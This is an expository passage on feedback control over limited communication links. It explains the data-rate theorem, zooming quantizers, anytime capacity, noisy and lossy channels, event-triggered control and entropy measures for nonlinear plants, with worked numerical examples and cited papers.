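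The volume argument doesn't settle whether the controller can hold the state at exactly the threshold. It can if there are no disturbances, as when a = 2 and the controller gets one answer per step, but Kostina and colleagues show that it can't if there are random disturbances. Their proof uses entropy power, which for any distribution is the variance of the bell curve with the same entropy. At each step, the plant multiplies the entropy power of the controller's uncertainty by a². The controller's R bits divide it by at most 4^R, and the disturbance then adds at least its own entropy power. With a = 2 and one bit per step, the division can at most cancel the multiplication, so the added disturbances make the entropy power grow without limit. With three symbols, it can settle, but at no less than 1.8 times the disturbance's entropy power.

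### A quantizer that zooms in and out

Showing that any rate above the threshold is enough requires describing a controller that works. Delchamps found that a quantizer with fixed bins is too coarse near zero. If it has finitely many bins, it also covers only a limited range. *Quantized Feedback Stabilization of Linear Systems* (Brockett and Liberzon, 2000) solves both problems by keeping the number of bins fixed and letting their size change. Its examples include a camera with a fixed number of pixels and a zoom lens, and a temperature sensor that reports only "normal", "too high" or "too low" but has adjustable thresholds.

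For a plant with one state variable, the method works as follows. The encoder and the controller both keep a number C, which is their current limit on the size of x. If x might be outside the range from −C to C, the controller does nothing and both sides increase C faster than the plant can increase x. This is zooming out. Once x is within the range, the encoder divides the range into M equal bins and sends the label of the bin that contains x. The controller then makes the correction that would bring the middle of that bin to zero. The bin is 2C/M wide, and the plant stretches it by a factor of a, so the new limit is

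C(next) = (a/M)·C

If M is greater than a, the limit shrinks at every step and x approaches zero. Both sides can calculate C from the messages alone, so the encoder never has to send it.

The table shows a plant with a = 1.5 controlled over a link that carries one bit per step. The state starts at 5 and C starts at 1. C quadruples at each step during zooming out.

| Step | C | x | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
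| 0 | 1 | 5 | outside |
| 1 | 4 | 7.5 | outside |
| 2 | 16 | 11.25 | inside |
| 3 | 24 | 16.88 | positive |
| 4 | 18 | 7.31 | positive |
| 5 | 13.5 | −2.53 | negative |
| 6 | 10.13 | 6.33 | positive |
| 7 | 7.59 | 1.90 | positive |
| 8 | 5.70 | −2.85 | negative |

At step 2, the encoder uses its one bit to report that x is within the range. The controller has no information yet about the sign of x and makes no correction, so both x and C grow by half. From step 3 onwards, C falls by a quarter at each step. The state x sometimes moves away from zero, as it does between steps 5 and 6, but it can never exceed C.

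One bit per step is more than this plant needs, since log₂ 1.5 is 0.58. A yes-or-no answer in three of every five steps, or 0.6 bits per step, is enough. Over five steps, the plant stretches the range by a factor of 1.5⁵ = 7.59 and the three answers divide it by 8, so the range shrinks by about 5 percent. An answer every second step would not be enough, because the plant stretches the range by 1.5² = 2.25 in two steps and one answer only halves it. Longer cycles allow rates closer to 0.58 bits per step.

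An encoder can divide its bits between two modes in the same way. Suppose a plant's modes have growth factors of 1.5 and 1.2 and the link carries one bit per step. In every five steps, the encoder spends three bits on the faster mode and two on the slower one. The slower mode's range grows by a factor of 1.2⁵ = 2.49 and the two bits divide it by 4, so it shrinks, as does the faster mode's range. The theorem's threshold for this plant is 0.85 bits per step. Baillieul had found a condition that guarantees bounded motion for several modes, but it in effect requires as many bits for each mode as the fastest one needs. For this plant, the requirement is 1.17 bits per step, so the condition does not guarantee that one bit is enough.

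Bringing the state to zero faster takes more bits. In *Minimum Rate Coding for LTI Systems Over Noiseless Channels*, Yüksel and Başar (2006) cite a result that if the error must shrink to a chosen fraction ρ of its size at each step, the data rate must exceed the sum of log₂(|λ|/ρ) over the unstable modes. If a = 2 and the error has to halve at each step, the threshold is log₂ 4, or two bits per step.

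The bins in this method are all the same width. Other research found that quantizers need the fewest bins, in a certain sense, when bin widths increase exponentially with distance from zero. These findings are compatible because they apply to different kinds of quantizer. One with fixed bins must handle both large and small errors, so it needs narrow bins near zero and can use wide ones further away. One that zooms has already adjusted to the size of the error, so it gains most by dividing the range evenly. Yüksel and Başar found that equal bins are both simple and efficient for linear plants, and Baillieul found that exponential spacing needs a higher data rate when the number of control values is close to the minimum.

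### Two commands and a one-millimetre pendulum

Baillieul's controller with only two commands, a push of fixed size b to the left or to the right, does not zoom. It fails when the growth factor a is above 2. Suppose the state x is positive and the controller pushes left, so that the next state is a·x − b. The push cancels the growth at x = b/(a − 1). Beyond that point, the state moves farther from zero even though the controller pushes toward zero. The same happens on the negative side, so the state must stay between −b/(a − 1) and b/(a − 1). But a push to the left moves a state just above zero close to −b, which is within these limits only if b is no greater than b/(a − 1), and therefore only if a is no greater than 2.

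The size of the push appears on both sides of this inequality and cancels out. With a = 3, the limits are at half the size of a push, so a push from near zero always overshoots them, whatever its size. This is why, as Baillieul remarked, the threshold depends on control information and not on control authority. A stronger push still lets the controller recover from a larger error.

Baillieul applied his continuous-time bound to a pendulum one millimetre long, balanced upright. Taking gravity as 10 metres per second squared, the growth rate is √(10/0.001) = 100 per second. The controller therefore needs more than about 144 bits per second (100 × 1.4427). For a one-metre pendulum, the threshold is about 4.6 bits per second.

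The threshold of 144 bits per second is the same whether the controller acts often with few possible commands or seldom with many. Baillieul showed that a controller that acts every h seconds needs at least e^(rh) distinct commands:

| Time between commands | Error growth between commands | Commands needed | Data rate (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 2.7 times | 3 | 158 |
| 0.05 s | 148 times | 149 | 144.4 |

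The first controller uses more bits because it needs a whole number of commands, and 3 is well above 2.7. The second wastes almost no bits, but its errors grow 148-fold before it can respond, so it would balance a pendulum very poorly even though it meets the condition for stability.

When Baillieul wrote, even the slowest telephone modem could easily have carried 1,000 bits per second. He was concerned about many devices sharing a noisy link. If a chip had 10,000 devices, each as unstable as this pendulum, together they would need at least 1.44 million bits per second.

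### Counting symbols

Many links send one symbol from a fixed set at each step, and the number of symbols in the set has to be whole. For a plant with one state variable and random disturbances, Kostina and colleagues proved that the smallest number that works is

M = ⌊a⌋ + 1

where ⌊a⌋ is the growth factor rounded down. This is the smallest whole number greater than a.

| Growth factor a | Threshold, log₂ a (bits per step) | Symbols needed | Bits per symbol |
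|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 3.5 | 1.81 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 2.32 |

The difference between the second and last columns comes from requiring the same set of symbols at every step. An encoder can narrow the gap by using short messages for common events and long ones for rare events. Yüksel and Başar also found that the result depends on how strictly one defines success. If the uncertainty must not increase at any step, an encoder using fixed-length messages needs the logarithm of a rounded up to a whole number. If the uncertainty only has to stay bounded in the long run, an average of log₂ a is enough.

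Engineers already knew the formula for M when disturbances have a maximum size. Disturbances without a maximum are harder to handle because one of them will eventually carry the state far outside the quantizer's range. If the quantizer has fixed bins, its output then shows only that the state is beyond the last bin, which isn't enough to determine how large a correction to make. Nair and Evans showed that a quantizer with fixed bins fails at any data rate.

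A quantizer that zooms out can recover, but the controller must know when to zoom out. Yüksel (2010), in *Stochastic Stabilization of Noisy Linear Systems With Fixed-Rate Limited Feedback*, used adaptive bins and treated the outermost ones as a signal that the state had left the range. His method needed ⌊a⌋ + 2 symbols, one more than the known minimum. The extra symbol makes little difference when the growth factor a is large, but Kostina and colleagues point out that many realistic systems have growth factors between 1 and 2. For these systems, Yüksel's result left open whether one bit per step was enough.

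They proved that it is, by using the same bit for two purposes at different times. Most of the time, the encoder reports the sign of x, as in the zooming example. At scheduled times, it instead reports whether x is still within the expected range. If x is outside the range, the controller stops making corrections while it and the encoder zoom out until they have found x again. The controller can always interpret each bit because it stores the schedule and the earlier answers.

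Each check uses a bit that could have halved the range, so checks must be rarer when the plant is more unstable. With a growth factor of 1.5, the range widens by half during a check, and each sign report narrows it by a quarter, so two sign reports after each check are enough to narrow the range overall. With a growth factor of 1.9, each sign report narrows the range by only 5 percent, so the encoder must send 13 after each check.

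This method's guarantee depends on how often very large disturbances occur. Engineers describe this with moments. The second moment of a disturbance is the average of its square, the third is the average of its size cubed, and so on. If the disturbances have a finite moment of order α, the method keeps every lower moment of the state bounded. To keep the average squared state bounded, for example, it needs disturbances with a finite moment of some order above 2. The size of the disturbances affects how far the state strays, but not the number of symbols.

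### What the encoder has to know

The zooming method works only if the encoder and the controller use the same current range. Franceschetti and colleagues state this condition explicitly when they reduce the whole feedback loop to a single link. The condition is usually easy to meet over an error-free link, because the encoder stores what it has sent and can compute every correction if it has the controller's rule.

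An encoder loses this knowledge if it has no memory, or if the controller also uses information from elsewhere, such as a second sensor. Suppose a = 2 and the controller knows x to within an interval two units wide, somewhere between −8 and 8. An encoder that knows this interval can send one bit to indicate which half contains x. Without that knowledge, it might divide the whole range into 16 one-unit slots and send the number of the one containing x. That takes four bits, three of which repeat what the controller already knows.

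A better code reduces this waste. The encoder can label the slots A, B, C, A, B, C and so on, and send only the letter. An interval two units wide overlaps at most three neighbouring slots, so the controller can identify the right one from the letter. This code needs 1.58 bits per step, compared with one bit for an encoder that knows the interval. If the encoder sends one longer message every ten steps, it needs 1,025 labels, and the average falls to just over one bit per step. An encoder that can't see the corrections can therefore sometimes avoid a much higher data rate, but only by sending messages less often.

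Large disturbances are a more serious problem for such an encoder. At each step, the plant doubles x and then adds the correction and the disturbance. An encoder with access to the correction can subtract it to find the disturbance exactly, and so detect when the state has moved outside the controller's expected range. Without that access, it can't distinguish a large disturbance from a large correction. It may go on sending A, B or C when the controller's uncertainty covers dozens of slots, and the controller may then pick the wrong slot and push x further from zero. Preventing this requires either extra bits, for more labels or regular checks, or a return link that reports the controller's actions to the encoder. A link that loses messages can cause the same problem, because the encoder can no longer tell which of its messages the controller has acted on.

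## What changes when the information is noisy, late or lost?

The data-rate theorem assumes a link that delivers every bit on time and without error. Radio links and crowded networks corrupt, delay or lose some messages. Replacing the data rate in the theorem with the link's capacity works for some noisy links but not others, because capacity doesn't measure how long the receiver has to wait.

### Why capacity is not enough

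A code that comes close to capacity needs long blocks. If each block takes 100 steps, an error in a plant with a = 2 grows by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, before the controller can decode the first block. Shorter blocks reduce the wait but leave more decoding errors, and the plant multiplies the effect of each one until the controller corrects it.

*The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* (Sahai and Mitter, 2006) gives an example in which a link's capacity does not show whether it can keep a plant stable. The plant has a growth factor of 1.5 and small random disturbances. At each step the sensor sends the exact value of x, and the link loses half of these messages at random. The link's capacity is infinite because an exact number has endlessly many digits. When a message arrives, the controller cancels x completely. When a message is lost, x² is multiplied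 by 1.5² = 2.25. Since half the messages are lost and 2.25 × 0.5 = 1.125 is greater than 1, the average of x² grows without limit. Yet a link that carries only one bit per step and never loses any can keep the same plant between −2 and 2 forever.

Shannon also defined a stricter measure, zero-error capacity, which counts only rates at which errors never occur. It is zero for the link that loses half its messages, because any number of losses can occur in a row. This measure is too pessimistic, because the average size of x, unlike the average of its square, stays bounded over that link (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is less than 1).

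The difficulty comes from being inside the feedback loop, where a controller's wrong correction becomes part of the next state and grows. Suppose another controller has already stabilized the plant, and an outside observer follows x over a second link that also loses half its messages. The observer can keep its average squared error bounded by guessing that x is zero whenever a message fails to arrive, and its wrong guesses don't affect the plant.

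### Anytime capacity

A controller can tolerate mistakes about the past if it corrects them soon enough. Sahai and Mitter built this idea into a new measure of a link. Suppose an encoder receives R new bits at every step, and a decoder at the other end keeps revising its guesses of all the bits so far. The link has anytime reliability α at this rate if, for every delay d, the probability that the decoder still has any bit wrong from d or more steps ago is at most

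K·2^(−αd)

where K is a constant. The anytime capacity C(α) is the highest rate at which the link can achieve reliability α. The decoder must have an answer ready at any time, and the answer must become more reliable the longer one waits.

Sahai and Mitter proved that a controller can keep the average of |x|^η bounded only if

C(η·log₂ a) ≥ log₂ a

The right-hand side is the familiar threshold from the data-rate theorem. The new requirement is that the reliability be at least η·log₂ a. A mistake that lasts d steps grows by a factor of a^d, which multiplies its contribution to the average of |x|^η by a^(ηd). The probability of such a mistake must therefore fall at least as fast as a^(−ηd), which equals 2^(−αd) with α = η·log₂ a. With a = 2, the controller needs a reliability of 1 to keep the average size of x bounded, 2 for the average square and 3 for the average cube. A link that exceeds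 the requirement is also good enough, provided that the sensor can find out what the controller received, which it can often do by watching how the plant responds.

The proof uses a working controller to send messages. It considers a simulated plant whose disturbances encode a message. Each bit becomes a small displacement that the plant magnifies at every step. If the controller keeps the state small, its corrections must have cancelled those displacements, so anyone who can see the corrections can read the message. If a bit is still unreadable after d steps, the state must be at least some constant times a^d. If the average of |x|^η is bounded, such large states are rare enough to give the required reliability.

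The measure matters most when several unstable modes share a link. Sahai and Mitter consider two modes with growth factors of 2^0.34 and 2^0.05, about 1.27 and 1.04. Over an error-free link, 0.392 bits per step are enough for both. The actual link carries one bit per step and loses 40 percent of them, so its capacity is 0.6 bits per step. The goal is to keep the average cube of the state bounded, which requires a reliability of 3 × 0.34 = 1.02 for the faster mode. For links that lose a fraction β of single bits, the anytime capacity is

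C(α) = α / (α + log₂[(1 − β)/(1 − β·2^α)])

With β = 0.4 and α = 1.02, this is about 0.38 bits per step, slightly too little. If the link treats all bits alike, the controller fails even though it has 1.5 times the capacity it needs. Giving the faster mode's bits priority solves the problem, because that mode needs only 0.341 bits per step at the high reliability. The slower mode's errors grow slowly, so its bits can wait.

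Capacity, by contrast, is a single number that covers every kind of message, so engineers can design a communication network without knowing what people will send over it. To design a network for control, they need to know which bits are urgent. Sahai and Mitter also found that, over typical noisy digital links, no controller can guarantee more than a bounded average of this kind, because a long run of errors will eventually carry the state past any fixed limit.

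### Links with a limited signal-to-noise ratio

For one important kind of noisy link, ordinary capacity is the right measure of whether a controller can keep a system stable. The transmitter sends a number, and the link adds noise drawn from a bell curve. The transmitter's power limits how large the numbers can be on average. Engineers describe such a link by its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is signal power divided by noise power. The link's capacity is ½·log₂(1 + SNR) bits per step.

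Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2007), in *Feedback Stabilization Over Signal-to-Noise Ratio Constrained Channels*, found how strong the signal must be if the controller is linear, so that each correction is proportional to the signals it receives. A controller with a fixed linear rule can stabilize a plant with one unstable mode if

SNR > a² − 1

With several unstable modes, the product of their eigenvalues' magnitudes replaces a. When a = 2, the signal-to-noise ratio must exceed 3, the ratio at which a link's capacity is one bit per step. This agrees with the data-rate theorem. The two results also agree for continuous-time plants, where the necessary capacity is again 1.44 bits per second for each unit of growth rate.

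One can check the figure of 3 by hand. Suppose the sensor sends x, the link adds noise n, and the controller applies u = −1.5(x + n). The next state is then 0.5x − 1.5n. If V is the average of x² and N is the noise power, V settles where V = 0.25V + 2.25N, so V = 3N. A controller that tries to cancel the whole error, with a factor of 2 instead of 1.5, needs a ratio V/N of 4 because it puts more of the noise into the plant. With a factor of 1.25, the ratio is about 3.6. Amplifying the signal before sending it doesn't help. If the sensor sends 10x, the noise disturbs x a tenth as much, so x becomes ten times smaller and the transmitted power stays the same.

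Sahai and Mitter's work explains why capacity is sufficient here. When the sender can see what the receiver got, each new transmission over such a link can correct the remaining error, and the probability of a mistake falls far faster than 2^(−αd) for any α. The link therefore has enough anytime reliability at every rate below capacity.

With delay, the thresholds for error-free and noisy links no longer match. Over an error-free link, a known delay does not change the threshold, because the controller can calculate what its own earlier corrections will do. Over a noisy link with a fixed linear controller, each extra step of delay multiplies the required signal-to-noise ratio by a², because the plant magnifies the effects of noise for longer before the controller can respond. For a = 2, one extra step raises the required ratio from 3 to 12, and two raise it to 48.

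Plants that first move the wrong way also need a stronger signal. A bicycle does this when its wheels swing briefly to the left at the start of a right turn. In the simplest case, the response is described by a rate z, and the plant's errors grow at a rate r. The required signal-to-noise ratio rises by a factor of ((z + r)/(z − r))², which is 9 when z is twice r and grows without limit as z approaches r. Braslavsky and colleagues showed that a controller whose rule varies in a rapid, repeating cycle can avoid almost all of this increase. But if z is close to r, even a small error in the designer's model of the plant can then make the loop unstable.

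Robustness is one reason to use linear controllers. A linear controller that works will keep working if the plant differs slightly from what the designer assumed. The coding schemes that reach the data-rate threshold are complicated, and their inventors did not claim that they tolerate errors in the model. *Linear Coding of LTI Sources Over Vector Gaussian Channels* (2026) considers several parallel noisy links and cites an earlier finding that, when each link has its own power limit, the requirement for stability depends on the directions of the unstable modes as well as their growth factors.

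### Lost measurements

Many networks deliver a measurement either intact or not at all. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004) write in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* that "significant delay is equivalent to loss", since a controller can't use a measurement that arrives too late. They were building networks of small wireless sensors to track moving vehicles and wanted to know how many lost measurements the control loop could tolerate.

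Their estimator is a Kalman filter, which predicts the state from the plant's rule and then corrects the prediction with each measurement, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. When a measurement is missing, the filter can only predict. For a plant with one state variable, the average squared error stays bounded only if the probability that a measurement arrives is greater than

1 − 1/a²

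The reasoning is the same as in Sahai and Mitter's example. Each lost measurement multiplies the squared error by a², where a is the plant's growth factor, so the probability of a loss times a² must be less than 1. With a = 2, more than three measurements in four must arrive. Sinopoli and colleagues simulated a plant with a growth factor of −1.25, for which the critical arrival probability is 36 percent. The estimation error grew dramatically when 30 percent of measurements arrived, but not when 40 percent did.

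Censi (2009), in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, argues that the plant's behavior does not change abruptly at this point, despite the word "critical". He showed that the average size of the error, without squaring, has a lower critical probability, 1 − 1/|a|. The same argument extends to the average cube, and the table gives the loss rate at which each average becomes unbounded.

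| Average of | a = 1.25 | a = 1.5 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the error's size | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| its square | 64% | 44% | 25% |
| its cube | 51% | 30% | 12.5% |

With a = 2 and 30 percent of measurements lost, the average squared error grows without limit, even though the controller has a fresh measurement in seven steps out of ten. Only about six steps in a million follow a run of ten or more losses, but such a run multiplies the error by at least 1,024 and its square by at least a million. Longer runs, though rarer, add even more to the average. The chance that the error exceeds any given size still settles to a constant value, whether the loss rate is above or below the critical probability. Censi also found that some ways of averaging the uncertainty give no critical probability.

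His objection is mathematically correct, but the threshold is still useful. If a machine breaks when the error passes some limit, its designer needs to know how often that will happen, and the averages of higher powers of the error bound this frequency more tightly. A critical loss rate has a meaning only after the designer has decided how rare large errors must be.

For plants with several state variables, Sinopoli and colleagues gave only upper and lower bounds on the critical probability. Mo and Sinopoli (2010) later calculated it under mild conditions in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*. The difficult cases arise when regular measurements show only part of the state at a time. Suppose a plant has eigenvalues 2 and −2, and the sensor measures only the sum of the two modes. Measurements at even steps then reveal one combination of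 the modes, and measurements at odd steps reveal another. If the link loses several odd measurements in a row, the even ones can't replace them. The highest tolerable loss rate falls from 25 percent to about 6 percent, because two steps pass between chances to learn each combination. Park and Sahai proved in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering* that measuring a continuously moving plant at slightly random times removes this problem. The highest tolerable loss rate then depends only on the largest eigenvalue, as it does with one state variable.

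### Links whose rate varies

A wireless link often carries more bits at some moments than at others. Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009), in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, found a condition that covers both this case and lost messages. If the link carries R bits at each step and R varies at random from step to step, a controller can keep the average of x² bounded if and only if

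a²·E[2^(−2R)] < 1

where E stands for the average over the possible values of R. Each step, the plant multiplies the squared error by a², and R bits can divide it by at most 2^(2R). If R never changes, the condition reduces to R > log₂ a, the data-rate theorem. If each message is either lost or carries unlimited bits, it reduces to the critical probability of Sinopoli and colleagues. For one-bit messages, it also agrees with Sahai and Mitter's formula for anytime capacity.

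Suppose that a = 2, each packet carries two bits, and the link loses 20 percent of packets. The average rate is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 bits per step, well above the threshold of 1. Each packet that arrives multiplies the squared error by 4/16 = 0.25, and each lost packet multiplies it by 4. The average factor is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1, so the condition just fails. A steady 1.6 bits per step would be enough, but here the packets that arrive cannot fully make up for the error's growth during the losses.

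Larger packets help only a little:

| Bits per packet | Loss rate at which control fails | Average rate at that point (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 23.8% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 24.7% | 3.0 |
| unlimited | 25% | unlimited |

Consecutive losses do more damage than scattered ones. Minero and colleagues hold the rate constant for blocks of n steps, so an outage multiplies the squared error by a^(2n). In the example with two-bit packets, the tolerable loss rate falls from 20 percent to 5.9 percent if outages last two steps, and to 1.5 percent if they last three. One can tell little about a link from its average rate, or even its loss rate, without knowing how long its outages last.

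### When the sensor doesn't know what arrived

Minero and colleagues assume that the link's current rate is available to both the encoder and the controller. If the link loses packets, the controller must therefore acknowledge each one it receives. The encoder can then calculate the controller's estimate of the state, as zooming quantizers require. *Remote State Estimation over Unreliable Channels with Unreliable Feedback* (2025) reports an earlier result on how the best message depends on such acknowledgments. The best linear encoder sends only the part of the measurement that the receiver could not have predicted, provided that the receiver acknowledges messages. Without acknowledgments, sending the whole state works better when losses are frequent enough, because the receiver can use that message even if it missed the previous ones.

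Acknowledgments can also be wrong. *Remote State Estimation with Unreliable Communication* (Tzortzis and Charalambous, 2026) studies a sensor that gets a one-bit acknowledgment, which noise sometimes flips. In the paper's example, the link loses 30 percent of packets and flips 30 percent of acknowledgments. When the sensor is told that a packet arrived, there is still about a 16 percent chance that it didn't. When it is told that a packet was lost, there is a 50 percent chance that the packet arrived. The sensor must therefore track the possible states of the receiver's estimate and the probability of each.

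Tzortzis and Charalambous showed that the list grows by at most one entry per step instead of doubling, even though each packet may or may not have arrived. Every packet contains the sensor's full current estimate, so a packet that arrives replaces the receiver's previous estimate, and all the earlier possibilities merge into one. In their simulation, the sensor tracked the receiver's estimate closely. But the simulated plant had a growth factor of 0.9, so old errors faded by themselves, and the simulation doesn't show how well the method would work on an unstable plant.

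*Remote Estimation over Packet-Dropping Wireless Channels with Partial State Information* (2025) considers a sensor that must choose, at each step, between sending a new packet and repeating one that failed. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (2025) considers a remote controller whose link delays and loses data in both directions. The controller has old information about the plant and can't confirm that its last command took effect, but it is designed to act as if every command arrived.

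### Information in timing and silence

In event-triggered control, a sensor reports only when the controller's estimate has become too inaccurate, whereas a sensor that reports at fixed times sends many messages when little has changed. Suppose the sensor on a one-metre stick sends a message whenever the estimate is wrong by one millimetre along the unstable mode. If the message arrives instantly, the controller knows the exact size of the error and needs only one bit to learn its direction. Until a message arrives, the controller knows that the error is below a millimetre. When one does arrive, the controller can use the time since the last correction to work out how much error that correction left. The error doubles every 0.22 seconds, so if the message comes 0.66 seconds after the correction, the correction left an error of an eighth of a millimetre.

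Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues (2016), in *The value of timing information in event-triggered control*, measured how much a controller gains from the timing of messages. With no delay and perfect clocks on both sides, a controller can stabilize the plant with any positive rate of transmitted bits, however low. The data-rate theorem still applies to what they call the information access rate, which covers everything the controller learns. The information transmission rate counts only the bits inside messages, and it can be lower because the controller also learns from their timing.

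An unknown delay makes the timing less informative. When a message arrives, the controller can infer only that the error reached one millimetre at some point within the longest possible delay. If that delay equals the doubling time, the error may now be anywhere between one and two millimetres. This range is as wide as the range from zero to one millimetre, so the timing no longer helps the controller. For the one-metre stick, this happens when the longest delay is 0.22 seconds.

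Khojasteh and colleagues give an example in which the growth rate is 5 per second and the estimation error has to shrink at 3 per second. With delays of up to 0.086 seconds, any positive transmission rate satisfies their bound. Above that, the required rate rises, reaching 11.5 bits per second at a delay of 0.139 seconds, the doubling time. The controller would need the same rate if it got no information from timing. With longer delays, the required rate rises further, towards about 31 bits per second. These figures apply to one rule for when to send messages, and another rule might do better at long delays.

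The basic pattern also holds for plants with disturbances of limited size. *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels* (2019) reports that their transmission rate can be lower than the data-rate theorem's threshold when delays are short, and that the required rate rises with the delay. Khojasteh and colleagues assume that every message arrives. If the link can lose messages, a long silence may mean either that the estimate is accurate or that a warning never reached the controller. The sensor can remove this ambiguity by regularly signaling that everything is in order, but these signals use up some of the transmissions that event triggering was meant to save.

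Many event-triggered schemes also need the sender and receiver to share a model of the plant or to update their records at the same moment. *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (Tallapragada and Cortés, 2014), for example, assumes synchronized clocks and known delays. *Robust stabilization with spiking neuronal communication* (Petri, Postoyan and colleagues, 2026) avoids these requirements by imitating nerve cells. The sensor feeds each measurement to two artificial neurons, one for positive values and one for negative. Each neuron adds up its input over time, sends a spike of fixed size when the total reaches a threshold, and starts again from zero. The spikes therefore become more frequent as the measurement moves further from zero. At the receiving end, a filter turns the spikes back into a smooth signal for the controller.

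Petri and colleagues proved that, despite disturbances and sensor noise, this arrangement can stabilize any linear plant that a controller could stabilize with ordinary measurements, as well as some nonlinear ones. It does not bring the state exactly to zero. Smaller spikes, with lower thresholds, keep the state closer to zero, but more of them are needed. Simulations of a one-joint robot arm confirmed this.

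Since timing, silence and bits can all carry information, a general limit has to count all the information about the state that affects the controller's actions. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026) used such a measure in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* to prove that the information rate must be at least the rate at which the system's entropy would begin to rise if control stopped. Their result applies to noisy systems whether or not they are unstable, and it relates the information rate to how tightly the controller holds the system. One of their examples is a switch that flips at random between two positions, on average once per second from either. Keeping it in the right position 70 percent of the time takes at least 0.49 bits per second. Keeping it there 99 percent of the time takes at least 6.5, and the requirement grows without limit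 as the target approaches 100 percent.

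## What changes when the system is nonlinear or poorly known?

The data-rate theorem assumes that the plant is linear and that the controller's designer knows exactly how it behaves. In a nonlinear plant, errors grow faster in some states than in others, so no single set of eigenvalues gives the required data rate. A different method of counting can still give that rate. Ignorance of the plant is a harder problem, because beyond a certain level no data rate is high enough to keep the plant stable.

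### Counting command sequences

By 2004, several groups had derived the eigenvalue sum under different assumptions about the encoder and the controller. In *Topological Feedback Entropy and Nonlinear Stabilization*, Nair, Evans and colleagues (2004) took this agreement as a sign that the threshold is a property of the plant alone. They wanted to define it without referring to encoders, controllers or links, just as Shannon defined the entropy of a message source without referring to any particular code.

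Their measure, topological feedback entropy, applies to a plant whose state has to stay within a chosen region. One can work it out in four steps:

1. Cover the region with overlapping patches. Give each patch a fixed sequence of commands that brings every state in the patch back inside the region by the end of the sequence.
2. Run the plant for many rounds. At the start of each round, note which patch the state is in and apply that patch's commands.
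3. Each possible record of patches picks out a group of starting states. Count the fewest groups that together cover the whole region.
4. Take the base-2 logarithm of this count and divide it by the number of time steps, which gives a rate in bits per step.

The topological feedback entropy is the lowest long-run rate that any choice of patches and commands can give. A stricter version requires the state to stay inside the region at every step, not only at the end of each round.

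For the linear plant with a = 2 and a region from −1 to 1, the volume argument behind the data-rate theorem gives the count. Each group of starting states doubles in width at every step, so keeping the state in the region for n steps takes at least 2ⁿ groups, or one bit per step.

Nair and colleagues proved that keeping the state in the region requires a data rate of at least the topological feedback entropy, and that some encoder and controller can do it at rates arbitrarily close to this limit. Their encoder sends one label for a whole run of rounds, chosen from a list of the patch sequences that occur. Naming the current patch in every round would waste bits on sequences that never occur.

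Fritz Colonius and Christoph Kawan later defined a similar measure, invariance entropy, for plants that move continuously. It is the rate at which the logarithm of the number of command sequences needed grows with time. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* explains that this measure counts command sequences directly because a controller with n bits can produce at most 2ⁿ of them. For plants that move in steps, invariance entropy is equivalent to topological feedback entropy.

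Nair and colleagues acknowledge that explicit formulas for both measures are hard to find for most plants. Their proofs also leave out disturbances, and they don't propose their controller for practical use.

### One plant, several thresholds

A linear plant has the same threshold whether the controller has to hold the state at a point or only within a region, whereas a nonlinear plant's threshold can depend on the goal. One example is the tent map, which doubles x if x is below one half and otherwise replaces it with 2(1 − x). The distance between nearby states doubles at each step, but the map folds the interval from 0 to 1 back onto itself, so x never leaves it. A controller that only has to keep x in this interval needs no information, and the topological feedback entropy is zero. Nair and colleagues use this map to show how their measure differs from ordinary topological entropy, which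 is the fastest rate at which an observer can gain information about a map's starting state. For the tent map, that rate is one bit per step.

Holding x at a particular point is harder. The tent map leaves x = 2/3 where it is, but a small error there doubles and changes sign at each step. To hold x at 2/3, the controller needs more than one bit per step. This follows from another result by Nair and colleagues, on bringing the state to an equilibrium and keeping it there. Near the equilibrium, the plant behaves almost like a linear one, whose eigenvalues come from the slopes of the plant's rule at that point. The threshold is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the magnitudes of the unstable eigenvalues, as in the linear theorem.

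The threshold for a one-metre pendulum therefore depends on its angle. The controller needs about 4.5 bits per second to balance it upright. If a constant torque supports the pendulum at 60 degrees from upright, the controller needs about 3.2, because the torque from gravity changes less with a small change of angle there. Below the horizontal, the pendulum has no unstable mode and the threshold is zero.

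These thresholds are long-run averages, and they can hide a much greater need for information at the start. In an earlier version of the proof, Nair, Evans and colleagues, in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, used a controller that works in two phases. It first uses a high data rate to bring the state close to the equilibrium, and then reduces the rate almost to the threshold. The first phase lasts for a limited time, so it has no effect on the long-run average. Consider a plant with the rule

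x(next) = 1.2x + x³ + u

The system's growth factor near zero is 1.2, so the long-run threshold is 0.26 bits per step. But if x can start anywhere between −1 and 1, the first step stretches this range from 2 units to 4.4. A yes-or-no answer, which carries one bit, can't keep x between −1 and 1, because it splits the stretched range into two parts and at least one of them is 2.2 or more units wide. So a link that exceeds the long-run threshold can still fail to keep x in range at the first step.

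When disturbances are random, a controller cannot rely on the state staying near one point. For a class of nonlinear plants with such disturbances, *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* gives lower bounds on capacity that depend on how strongly the plant stretches uncertainty at each point and how much time the state spends there. In a linear plant the stretching is the same everywhere, so where the state spends its time does not matter.

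Engineers usually want good performance as well as stability. *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control* (2026) considers how many bits a controller needs to keep its total cost below a chosen level over a limited period. To within a logarithmic term, this number is the smallest possible directed information, a measure of how much information the controller receives from the states over time. Methods exist for calculating the long-run value for linear plants with Gaussian noise, but finding similar methods for nonlinear plants is still an open problem.

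### A growth factor known only within limits

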